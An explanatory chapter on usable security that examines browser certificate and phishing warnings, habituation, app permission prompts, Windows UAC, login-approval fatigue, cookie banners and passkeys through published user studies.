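A single bug in the antivirus program Avast caused about 1.5 million warnings a week until the company fixed it. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose own errors set off the most warnings. This is worrying because it teaches people to click through warnings on sites where they pay their taxes.

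These reports show that ordinary errors are common enough to hide a small number of attacks. They can't show how rare real attacks are, since an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose attackers intercept one in every million encrypted connections, and the browser warns about every attack but also mistakenly warns about 1.5% of the connections that nobody is attacking. The attack rate is invented, but the error rate is close to the 1.54% that, according to Acer and colleagues, an earlier study of ten American research, government and university networks found.

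A million connections then produce one real alarm and about 15,000 false ones. The chance that any given warning is real is

0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.015 × 0.999999) ≈ 1 in 15,000.

Someone who ignores every warning will therefore be right about 15,000 times for each time they are wrong. At one warning a month, they would wait 1,250 years on average for a real attack. Each time they click through a warning, they reach the page they wanted, which strengthens the habit. Even a real attack might not break the habit, because the attacker can pass along the genuine page and the user may never notice.

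The habit can also be reasonable. Suppose it wastes a dollar's worth of time to turn back at a false alarm, or about four minutes at the wage Herley used. Turning back every time would then cost about $15,000 for each attack it prevented, so it would be worthwhile only if an attack would do more harm than that. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Attacks per million connections | False alarms per million | Chance that a warning is real | Loss above which it pays to turn back |
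|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | $15,000 |
| A network under heavy attack | 1,000 | 14,985 | 1 in 16 | $15 |
| A hundred times fewer errors | 1 | 150 | 1 in 151 | $150 |

A Syrian dissident should therefore take seriously a warning that an office worker in Ohio can usually ignore, even though both see the same page. The last row may be closer to most people's experience than the first, since Felt and colleagues found that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month. It also shows how much browser makers can gain by eliminating errors, since each warning in that row is about a hundred times more likely to be real, even though users are no more careful or better informed.

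Users who understand what causes warnings can judge which ones matter more. A bank is unlikely to let its certificate expire, so a warning on a bank's site deserves more attention than one on a local club's. However, some novices in an interview study that Felt and colleagues cite thought they could ignore a warning on a bank's site because banks have good security.

### Laboratory studies

Phishing warnings have far fewer false alarms than certificate warnings, so people have much better reason to heed them. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong tested whether people heeded phishing warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises the experiment along with other early work.

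Sixty people came to a laboratory for what they thought was a study of online shopping. When they checked their email, they found real order confirmations mixed with fake ones sent by the researchers. Anyone who clicked a link in a fake confirmation saw one of three phishing warnings. Two were active, meaning they interrupted the user, and the third was passive.

| Warning | Participants who fell for the phishing |
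|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | 0% |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 45% |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 90% |

The percentages are rough because only sixty people were divided among several groups, but a gap between 0% and 90% is too large to be due to chance. Passive warnings also did badly in an earlier study of browser toolbars, where 20 of 30 participants fell for at least one attack. Interrupting people was not enough, though, since almost half of those who saw Internet Explorer's active warning still gave up their details.

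Joshua Sunshine and colleagues turned to certificate warnings in *Crying Wolf* (2009). They first asked 409 people online how they would respond to the warnings in three browsers, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. Then they brought 100 people into a laboratory and had them look up information on their own bank's website and in a university library catalogue, with a certificate warning in the way each time. Many more people continued than the survey had suggested:

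| Browser | Clicked through: bank | Clicked through: library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

Participants were only slightly more careful with their bank accounts than with a library catalogue, which suggests few thought about what an attacker could gain. Firefox 3's warning did best, but this may be partly because it took several steps to dismiss. Some participants found it so complicated that they asked to use a different browser, presumably because they still wanted to continue but couldn't work out how.

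Other laboratory results were similarly poor. In a 2006 study, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it, even though they knew the researchers wanted them to look for signs of fraud. Only one could later say what the warning had been about.

Andreas Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the *Crying Wolf* experiment with a more representative group and also saw high click-through rates, 80% for Firefox 3.5 and 72% for Internet Explorer 7. But when they asked participants why they had continued, 46% said they had felt safe in the laboratory or had wanted to finish the task. The researchers concluded that the setting had inflated the results of both studies.

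### Warnings in everyday use

Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt avoided the laboratory altogether. Chrome and Firefox ask users whether they will share statistics about how they use the browser. From those who agreed, Akhawe and Felt collected 25.4 million responses to real warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The click-through rates were:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
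| Malware (malicious software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of these six warnings, and they heeded Firefox's malware warning more than nine times out of ten. Many security experts had believed that users ignore all warnings. Edward Felten and Gary McGraw, for example, had written that a user choosing between security and dancing pigs will pick the pigs every time. If people were incapable of paying attention to warnings, they should have ignored all six at high rates.

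False alarms may also help explain the pattern. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on Google's list of dangerous sites, which included very few sites by mistake. People clicked through these warnings much less often than they clicked through certificate warnings, most of which were false alarms. The warnings also differed in wording and design, so accuracy may not fully explain the difference.

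Some of the difference between the browsers arose because Firefox normally remembered a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. In Firefox they see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome they see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90%.

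Chrome also refused to let users continue to certain important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter, if the certificate was faulty. Such refusals made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and the click-through rates don't include them. If users would have been careful on those sites anyway, excluding these warnings makes Chrome's rate higher. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

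Users also showed signs of warning fatigue. In Chrome, they clicked through 81.8% of warnings about certificates from an unknown authority, the most common error, and dealt with half of these warnings within about 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57.4% of the much rarer warnings about expired certificates and took about a second longer over them. Fatigue from frequent warnings could explain these differences, but expired certificates may also be more surprising because they tend to appear on sites that worked the day before.

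Technical skill didn't seem to make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, which is popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for those on Windows. Linux gives some protection against malware, but it doesn't stop users from typing a password into a fake site. Offering more information made little difference either, because users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

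The people who agreed to share these field data may be unusual, and the figure for Firefox's certificate warning comes from only 10,976 warnings, all in test versions of the browser. The researchers also couldn't tell whether users made the right decisions about certificate warnings, because they did not know which ones were false alarms. Nearly every malware warning was correct, so Chrome's 23.2% still amounts to roughly 1.4 million visits to dangerous pages in about a month.

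### Redesigning Chrome's warning

Chrome's certificate warning had performed so much worse than Firefox's that Google tried copying Firefox's. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reports 130,754 responses from randomly chosen Chrome users who were shown one of seven warnings over ten days in August 2013.

| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
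|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| With a drawing of a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a drawing of a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning without its picture | 55.9% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning in Google's style | 55.8% |

The researchers included the faces because earlier experiments had found that people behave better near pictures of watching eyes, but the faces had little effect. The copy of Firefox's warning had a larger effect, and since only the warning's appearance had changed, its design must account for about 12 points of the gap between the browsers. The copy left out a final dialog box that the real Firefox had. Allowing for that, the researchers estimated that design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap in total.

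The copied warning took two clicks to dismiss, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second, apparently because they had already made up their minds. By contrast, about 15% of the people who reached Firefox's final dialog box, which contained more technical detail, turned back. An extra step may therefore need to be harder than a single click to have much effect.

*Improving SSL Warnings* describes the next redesign, which aimed to help users understand the warning and make an informed decision or, failing that, to persuade them to turn back. The new warning replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with one short sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, such as passwords, messages, or credit cards.

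They then tested understanding with 7,537 answers to one-question online surveys. One question asked what might happen to a person who ignored the warning while checking email. People could answer that the computer might get malware or, correctly, that a hacker might read the email. With the old Chrome text, 37.7% of people got it right. The new text raised this to 49.2%, about the 50% expected from random guessing.

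The team also asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. The correct answer was bank statements, but only 18% of people who read the new text chose it. Most thought everything was at risk, including documents on their own computer. The text of the warnings in Firefox, Safari and Internet Explorer did no better. The team had followed the standard advice to be brief, simple and specific. They found that these goals conflict, because nobody can fully explain a network attack in one plain sentence.

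What people did was a different matter. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". The researchers tested it on early versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014:

| Text | Design | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.1% |
| New | Old | 67.9% |
| New | New, grey background | 41.7% |
| New | New, yellow background | 46.7% |

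The new text alone made almost no difference, while the new design prevented more than a quarter of all click-throughs. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the click-through rate fell from 63% to 38%. The warning changed the behavior of millions of people but did little to improve their understanding.

Judged by the 1975 principle, the redesign helped people act safely by habit but did little to give them an accurate picture of the danger. This helps anyone under attack, but if most certificate warnings are false alarms, then most of the extra people who turned back gave up on pages that nobody was attacking. The researchers also worried that some users would not find the hidden link and would switch to another browser. They could not count these users directly, but they found no complaints about the problem in Chrome's help forum.

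### Habituation and changing appearances

A quick click may mean that someone has stopped paying attention, or that they have correctly recognised a false alarm. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues tried to observe habituation more directly, using an MRI scanner to track people's brain activity as they repeatedly saw security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and continued to fall after that.

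The team also tried polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear. The brain's response to these declined more slowly. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements also found that people got less used to the changing warnings.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), the same group scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over a longer period, a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. As before, changing the warnings' appearance reduced the decline. The group then ran a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about what the apps could access. People heeded fewer warnings as the weeks went by, but those who saw changing designs were still heeding most of them at the end.

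These studies are good evidence that habituation begins quickly and does not depend on laziness. They apply less clearly to browsers, because a person in a scanner sees more warnings in an hour than most Chrome users saw in a year. Reduced brain activity also isn't always a problem, since drivers can obey a stop sign without studying it. The three-week experiment is more persuasive because it measured what people did, but it was too short to show whether the benefit lasts for years.

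Several months after Chrome released its redesigned warning, the click-through rate was 39%, almost the same as just after the release. This suggests that the warning did not work only because it was unfamiliar, since people would then have clicked through more often as they got used to it. The warning may have kept its effect because people rarely saw it, or because the blue button influenced even people who did not read the text.

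Changing a warning's appearance wins back users' attention, but most of the time there is still nothing wrong, so they may eventually come to treat every version as a false alarm. If genuine warnings can look like almost anything, users may also find fake ones harder to recognise.

### Removing the false alarms

The other approach is to stop the false alarms. Felt, who had led the redesigns of Chrome's warning, also worked with Acer and colleagues to trace the causes of certificate errors in 2017. The team made four changes to Chrome, which they expected to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings.

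Chrome began to show users with wrong clocks a page with instructions to correct the time. People fixed the clock in 53% of these cases, compared with 3.9% when they saw the usual warning. An attacker might try to make an attack look like a clock problem, so users could not continue past the page without fixing the clock.

At first Chrome checked whether the clock was wrong by comparing it with the date of its own software, which caught only 68% of cases. It then began getting the correct time from a Google server, which raised the figure to 96%.

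On Android, Chrome began fetching missing certificates itself, so users did not have to do or learn anything. Missing certificates had caused 36% of warnings on Android, and by August 2017 they caused 3%. The third change added a list of known network login pages, so that Chrome could ask people to log in to the Wi-Fi instead of warning them about an attack. The last change sent users to the version of a site's address that worked when its certificate covered the address with "www" but not without it, or the other way round.

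Google could not repair the websites themselves. In a survey of 755 web developers that Acer and colleagues cite, two-thirds of those with faulty certificates had used them on purpose, and some gave the cost of a proper certificate as a reason. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, removed that cost when it began issuing free certificates in 2015. A program on the server can request a certificate and renew it automatically, so nobody has to remember the expiry date.

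Encrypted browsing then spread quickly, partly because of free certificates. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), 30% to 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015. By about 2020 the share was 95% to 99%, and it has hardly changed since.

### Warnings before unencrypted sites

When much of the web was unencrypted, browsers could not interrupt people at every unencrypted page, so Chrome instead put the words "Not Secure" beside the address. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why Google came to consider this inadequate. People often overlook passive labels, as the laboratory studies had found. The label also appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have read or altered the page. And many old links open an unencrypted address before redirecting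 to an encrypted one, too briefly for any label to appear but long enough for an attacker to intercept the connection.

Since 2022, Chrome had offered a stricter setting that tries to reach every site over HTTPS and displays a full-page warning if it can't. In October 2025, Google announced that it would turn this setting on for everyone a year later. More than a billion people who had chosen extra protection against dangerous sites would get it first, in April 2026.

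The main risk was that people would see too many warnings. About one page in fifty was still unencrypted, and a warning for each would have quickly become a nuisance. Google took two steps to prevent this:

- Chrome warns about a site on the first visit, then stays quiet unless the user has gone at least two weeks without visiting it.
- It does not warn about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router or a company's internal site. These cannot easily get certificates, and an attacker would have to be on the same local network to exploit them.

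In a trial on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

The change shipped on schedule, and on 21 October 2026 DeBlasio and colleagues announced that it was on by default for all Chrome users. The early figures, which Pogorelec (2026) quotes in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, were better than the trial had suggested. In a given week, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Warnings were even rarer on phones. Users can turn the warnings off in Chrome's settings, as Oberoi (2026) explains in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*.

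These figures measure how often people see the warning, not how often they heed it. The new warning appears only when the connection is unencrypted, but an attack on any particular visit is still very unlikely. People who often visit old websites will probably learn to click through. Most others will see the warning too rarely to form a habit of doing so, and they can expect to lose very little by turning back.

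Keeping false alarms rare takes continual work, partly because tightening security creates new ones. When Chrome stopped accepting certificates that relied on an outdated method called SHA-1, sites still using them caused 9.4% of all certificate warnings in February and March 2017. By June their share had fallen to 2.7%.

Chrome users could soon see more false alarms. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with a widely used type of key called P-256, to prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Any site that still depends on such an authority will then trigger a full-page warning. Google has contacted the authorities and given websites a little over three months to obtain new certificates. The number of false alarms will depend largely on how many sites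 do so in time.

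## Permission dialogs, login approvals and consent banners

A browser warning signals a possible problem, but a permission prompt can appear when nothing is wrong, such as when an app requests the phone's location or an installer tries to change system files. The prompt is needed because the computer can't determine whether the user wants this to happen. By Cranor's standard, that is a good reason to involve a person, since the answer depends on something only they know.

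People mostly install programs they want and log in to their own accounts, so approving requests out of habit is usually right. But a mistaken approval can have lasting effects. An app allowed to read someone's location may collect it for years, whereas clicking through a certificate warning is a risk on one visit. The company that asked can also cite the approval later as proof that the user agreed.

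### Permissions at installation

Early Android phones showed a list of permissions just before installing an app, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. Google chose this moment because it feared that prompting people while they used their apps would teach them to say OK to everything.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, examined whether people read the permissions list. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also met 25 people in a coffee shop and, without mentioning security, watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the 24 whose attention they could judge, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

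Reading Android's permission list would not have helped most users much. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions. The marking was strict, and about half of all answers included at least one correct choice, but some of the mistakes were serious. For example, Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app make calls.

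Only 9 of 25 people in the coffee shop correctly said whether an app on their own phone could send text messages, which is no better than guessing. To conclude that an app couldn't send texts, a user had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending them, one of 134.

The lists were also too common to stand out, since about 90% of apps requested at least one permission. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped because so many of them did.

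In the survey, 57% said they had rejected an app because of its permissions. Only 20% of the people interviewed could give details of having done so, which is probably the better estimate. Users could refuse a permission only by rejecting the whole app, so a person who wanted an app's coupons but did not want to share their contacts had to give up the coupons.

### How often apps use their access

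Android apps use permissions too often for the system to ask the user each time. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. Three-quarters of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly because the screen was off.

Many of these requests were harmless, such as checks for an internet connection. For location, text messages and browsing history, apps made 11,598 requests per person per day, and 5,111 of those exposed data. That is one exposure every 17 seconds. (The paper gives this rate, 213 an hour, as the rate of all such requests, but its daily counts show that it covers only those that exposed data.)

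At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. They objected to 29% of requests from an app they were using and 43% of requests from an app in the background. The most common objection was that the app did not need the data. For example, one participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

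These refusals were hypothetical and took no effort, so people might have allowed more requests if blocking one could have stopped an app from working. An earlier system that withheld data from apps or gave them fake data broke a third of the apps its developers tested.

### Asking at the moment of use

The compromise was to ask the first time an app used a sensitive permission, as iPhones already did. Android adopted this approach with version 6 in 2015. A person who has just tapped a camera button can see why the app needs the camera, and can refuse the request and still keep the app.

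The weakness of asking at first use is that the answer covers every later use. Someone may share their location to find a nearby restaurant, and the app can then use it for advertising. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 people for an average of 32 days, occasionally asking whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Asking at first use gave the answer people wanted 84% of the time, compared with 25% for asking at installation. The researchers had earlier estimated that asking at first use failed more than half the time, so the exact failure rate is uncertain.

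The researchers also trained a program to predict each person's answers from past choices and circumstances, such as whether the app was on the screen. The program was meant to prompt people only when a prediction was uncertain, and its predictions matched their answers at least 95% of the time.

In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded people's real choices. Their app ran for 30 days on the phones of 1,719 people in ten countries and territories and logged about 36,000 decisions.

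| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 16.7% |
| User expected the request | 12.2% |
| User did not expect the request | 26.9% |
| App explained the request first | 7.1% |
| App gave no explanation | 15.4% |

People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they did not expect. Their reasons for refusing were mostly sensible, for instance that they didn't use the feature or that the app shouldn't need the permission. The most common reason was that they could grant the permission later, which was not possible with the old list shown at installation.

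The figures on explanations are less convincing. Many apps first explain a request on their own screen, which has a "Not now" button. If the user presses it, Android's official prompt never appears. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals but left them out of their rates. Adding them would raise the refusal rate after an explanation from 7.1% to roughly 28%, so explanations may have moved refusals to an earlier screen without reducing them. Another study that Cao and colleagues cite found that many apps gave incorrect reasons for their requests, so even an explanation that persuades users may not inform them.

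Android later added options between allowing and denying access. Version 10 let people share their location with an app only while using it, and two-thirds of those who granted location access on that version chose this option. Version 11 added one-time permission.

### Website notifications

Websites also ask for permissions, and most of their requests are unwelcome. In Chrome, 74% of permission prompts were requests to send notifications, according to *"Shhh...be Quiet!"* (2021). Users granted only 10% of these on desktop and 21% on Android. Google tested a quieter prompt, which reduced unnecessary actions by up to 30% while lowering the share of requests granted by less than 5%.

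Chrome then began to predict, on the user's device, which prompts the user would not want. *Don't Interrupt Me* reports that these predictions were correct more than 99% of the time, and that most of the 13,100 people surveyed were not very uneasy about Chrome quieting prompts for them. Android Authority reports that Chrome 155 for Android will replace the prominent notification prompt with a smaller one that lets people carry on browsing.

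Low approval rates don't mean that people consider each request carefully. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024), which draws on data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome, found that people were most likely to ignore or dismiss prompts about location or notifications. Ignoring a notification prompt is safe because the website can't send notifications unless the user agrees. But when people must approve a request to continue, inattention leads them to approve it.

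### Windows User Account Control

Windows Vista, released in 2007, required many such approvals. Most home computers had a single account with full administrative powers, so any program the owner ran could change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) let administrators work with ordinary powers most of the time. When a program needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and displayed an approval prompt. Zurko and Simon had noted how hard it is to give people only the powers they need for each task, and UAC was an attempt to do so for millions of users.

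Fathi (2008) reports in *User Account Control* that people saw a UAC prompt in half of their sessions during the feature's first months. Windows caused about 40% of the prompts. One customer complained of being asked to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after an update. Microsoft worried that they were responding out of habit.

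The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users consider each prompt carefully. If one prompt in a thousand came from a malicious program, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. A laboratory study provides better evidence. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. With new designs that showed where a file came from and who had published it, 83% could explain the prompt, though the test did not show whether they would refuse a malicious request.

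UAC had a clearer effect on software companies. Programs that caused a prompt each time they ran annoyed customers, so developers had a reason to stop demanding administrative powers they did not need. The number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. This may be partly because people install more software on new computers, but the fall is probably too large for that to explain all of it. *User Account Control*, a 2009 Microsoft article with the same title as Fathi's, said that the approval step was mainly for convenience, not security. Without it, most people would have switched to an administrator account and stayed there.

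By default, Windows 7 prompted users when a program tried to change the system but no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves (Microsoft, *User Account Control (UAC) – quick update*). *Update on UAC* (DeVaan, 2009) describes a comparison of this setting with the old one during development. People became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about 1 in 7 sessions under the old setting and 1 in 24 under the new one.

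The two groups had similar rates of malware infection. DeVaan does not give the group sizes or the number of infections, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, if the extra prompts had been stopping a lot of malware, removing them should have visibly raised the infection rate.

Readers of DeVaan's article objected that UAC did not prompt users about changes to its own setting, because it treated that setting like other Windows settings. A malicious program could therefore imitate the user's keystrokes and turn UAC off without causing a prompt. The readers pointed out that people hardly ever change this setting, so a prompt for it would bother almost nobody. Microsoft relented and added one before Windows 7 went on sale.

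### Login approvals

Because thieves often steal passwords, many organisations require a second proof of identity at login. A popular method uses an app on the employee's phone. After the employee types the password on a computer, the app displays a prompt to approve or deny the login, and the employee taps a button.

An attacker who has the password can trigger the same request. If the employee refuses, the attacker tries again, perhaps dozens of times and in the middle of the night. Some people eventually approve a request by mistake or to make the phone stop. In September 2022, an attacker who had a contractor's password broke into Uber's internal systems this way. The contractor rejected the first requests but eventually accepted one.

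The attacker needs only one approval, so even a small chance of a mistake adds up over repeated requests. Suppose, for illustration, that the employee has a 2% chance of approving any one request. An attacker who sends 30 requests then succeeds 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰), and one who sends 100 succeeds 87% of the time. Limiting the number of requests helps for the same reason that limiting password guesses does.

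An attacker can also succeed with a single login request, without relying on fatigue. If it arrives at nine in the morning, when the employee is logging in anyway, it may look just like the one they were expecting.

Number matching deals with both problems. The login screen displays a short number, usually two digits, which the employee has to type into the phone. During an attack, the number is on the attacker's screen, where the employee can't see it. The employee can no longer approve a login by tapping without thinking, and a random guess at two digits has about a one in a hundred chance of being right. If the employee is logging in at the same moment and types the number from their own screen, it will almost certainly not match the attacker's.

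With the plain button, the employee had to judge whether a request was genuine, with little to go on. With number matching, the employee types two digits shown on the login screen, and the software checks them to confirm that the employee is looking at that screen. Typing the digits is the only extra work for the genuine user. Microsoft made the method compulsory in its own login app in 2023.

The benefit of number matching is hard to measure because a login service can count approvals but often can't tell which requests came from attackers. An attacker can get around number matching by phoning the employee, posing as the IT department and reading out the number. A fake login page can also show the real number to anyone fooled into using it.

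### Cookie banners

Websites introduced cookie banners, which may be the most familiar consent prompt, in response to European law. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that the site or an advertising company can recognise the visitor later. EU rules require the visitor's consent for any cookie that is not needed for the service the visitor asked for. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, that consent must be informed and freely given.

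Banner design has a large effect on people's answers. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), examined banners on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimum conditions they had drawn from European law, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. They also showed different banners to 40 people browsing the web. Removing the refuse button from the first page, so that refusing took more clicks, raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample is small, but moving a button should not have changed so many answers if most participants had been acting on a settled view about tracking.

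In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law outlined in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Article 88b would have let people set their cookie choice once in the browser and required websites to respect it. According to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"), this could have freed the European internet from cookie banners (Dachwitz, 2026).

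The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the article on binding browser signals from its version on 18 June 2026 after intensive lobbying. In September, 19 groups asked the EU to restore the signals, as Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October without them. A website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). It would not need consent for cookies that limit how often someone sees the same advert, or that measure adverts chosen to suit the page rather than the visitor. The web page for the press release announcing the agreement, *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026), has a cookie banner that lets visitors refuse with one click.

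None of this is law yet. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the Council. The four-month wait would spare people from refusing the same site on every visit, but someone who regularly visits a hundred sites and refuses them all could still face 300 banners a year. With a browser setting, they would need to answer only once.

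### Decisions and formalities

A prompt informs a decision if people's answers depend on what they are agreeing to. A user who approves 90% of requests is protected if the refused ones are suspicious, but not if they are chosen at random. By this test, asking for permission at first use does fairly well, because people refuse unexpected requests much more often than expected ones. Cookie banners do badly, because people's answers depend heavily on where the buttons are.

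Even a well-timed prompt needs to give people enough context to judge the request. Vista's prompts and plain login approvals both appeared at the moment of the action, but they did little to help people tell a good request from a bad one. Both improved when designers added context, such as a program's publisher or a number on the login screen.

Context in a prompt is of little use to people who have stopped reading prompts, so designers also need to limit how often prompts appear and choose carefully which ones to remove. Most of the User Account Control (UAC) prompts in Windows Vista interrupted people who had just asked for the change, so Windows 7 could drop many of them. The prompt for turning off UAC was worth keeping because it appeared rarely and turning UAC off would disable all the other UAC prompts.

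People must also be able to refuse without losing what they came for. The old Android list didn't allow this, so it failed even the few who read and understood it. If people can refuse a permission now and grant it later, they have a reason to think about their answer, and the app can work in the meantime.

The company that designs a prompt may not want users to make a real decision. Microsoft had good reason to fix UAC, because customers blamed Windows for the interruptions. But a website that earns money from tracking gains from each visitor who gives in, so it has little reason to make refusing easy or to stop asking. Better designs for cookie banners also exist, but websites probably won't adopt them widely unless the law requires it.

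## Passkeys

Number matching still fails against a convincing fake login page. With passkeys, software checks the site's identity. A passkey is a cryptographic key pair that is stored on the user's device or in a password manager and works only on the website where the user created it. To log in, people unlock the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, which most of them already do many times a day.

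### Creating and using a passkey

Suppose Ben wants a passkey for his bank, whose website is at bank.example. The steps, which Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, describe in more technical terms, are:

1. The bank's website sends Ben's browser its name and a challenge, a random number that the bank will not use again.
2. The browser confirms that the name matches the address of the page, then passes the request to the authenticator. This is the part of Ben's phone, computer or password manager that looks after his keys.
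3. Ben unlocks the authenticator with his fingerprint.
4. The authenticator creates a new key pair for this one account. It stores the private key along with the bank's name, and sends back the public key.
5. The bank saves the public key with Ben's account.

When Ben logs in later:

1. The bank sends a new challenge.
2. The browser gives the authenticator the address of the page that Ben is really on.
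3. The authenticator looks for a passkey for that address and asks Ben to unlock it.
4. It uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address together.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Ben's fingerprint only unlocks the key on his device, so the bank never receives the fingerprint. The challenge is different for each login, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded signature. Someone who steals the bank's database gets only public keys, which verify logins but can't be used to log in. Because the private key is randomly generated, the thief can't feasibly guess it as they could a password.

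### Why a fake site gains nothing

Suppose an email convinces Ben that the bank has frozen his account, and he follows its link to bank-help.example, which shows a perfect copy of the bank's login page. Any password he entered would go to the attacker. A code sent to his phone would not protect him, because the attacker could type it into the real site a few seconds later.

If Ben uses a passkey, the attacker can still open the real login page, collect a genuine challenge and forward it to him. But Ben's browser identifies the fake page's address as bank-help.example, and his authenticator has no passkey for that address. The fake page could prompt him to create one, but this would produce a new key pair that is not registered with the real bank. Even if the right key signed the challenge, the signature would cover the wrong address and the bank would reject it.

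Ben never sees the private key, so he can't give it away even if a fake site fools him. This matters because people rarely notice the signs, as the bank login study showed.

The protection covers only the login. A fake site can still ask for a card number, and malicious software on Ben's computer can act in his name once he has logged in. Websites also have to do some of the checking. *The State of Passkeys*, an academic study, tested 15 types of attack on 103 websites. Of these sites, 53 were vulnerable to at least one attack with a high severity score, and 18 had critical flaws of a kind that lets attackers take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock users out. These flaws are in particular websites, not in the design of passkeys, and a site can fix them without its users having to learn anything.

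### Keys that users never handle

Passkeys use public-key cryptography, which most participants in Whitten and Tygar's PGP study failed to use correctly, but software now creates, stores and chooses the keys. Logging in is also an easier problem than encrypting email. To encrypt an email safely, the sender must first find out which key really belongs to the recipient. A website only has to check that the person logging in has the private key that matches the public key it saved earlier, so users don't have to fetch or compare anyone else's keys.

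In *SSH-Passkeys*, Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner (2025) tested how much difference it makes when software handles the keys. Administrators and programmers usually log in to remote servers with SSH. It can use key pairs instead of passwords, but users have to create the keys and copy the public one to the server themselves. The researchers built an add-on that let people use passkeys instead, then asked 40 computer science students in Germany and the United States to set up access to a server, randomly assigning half to each method.

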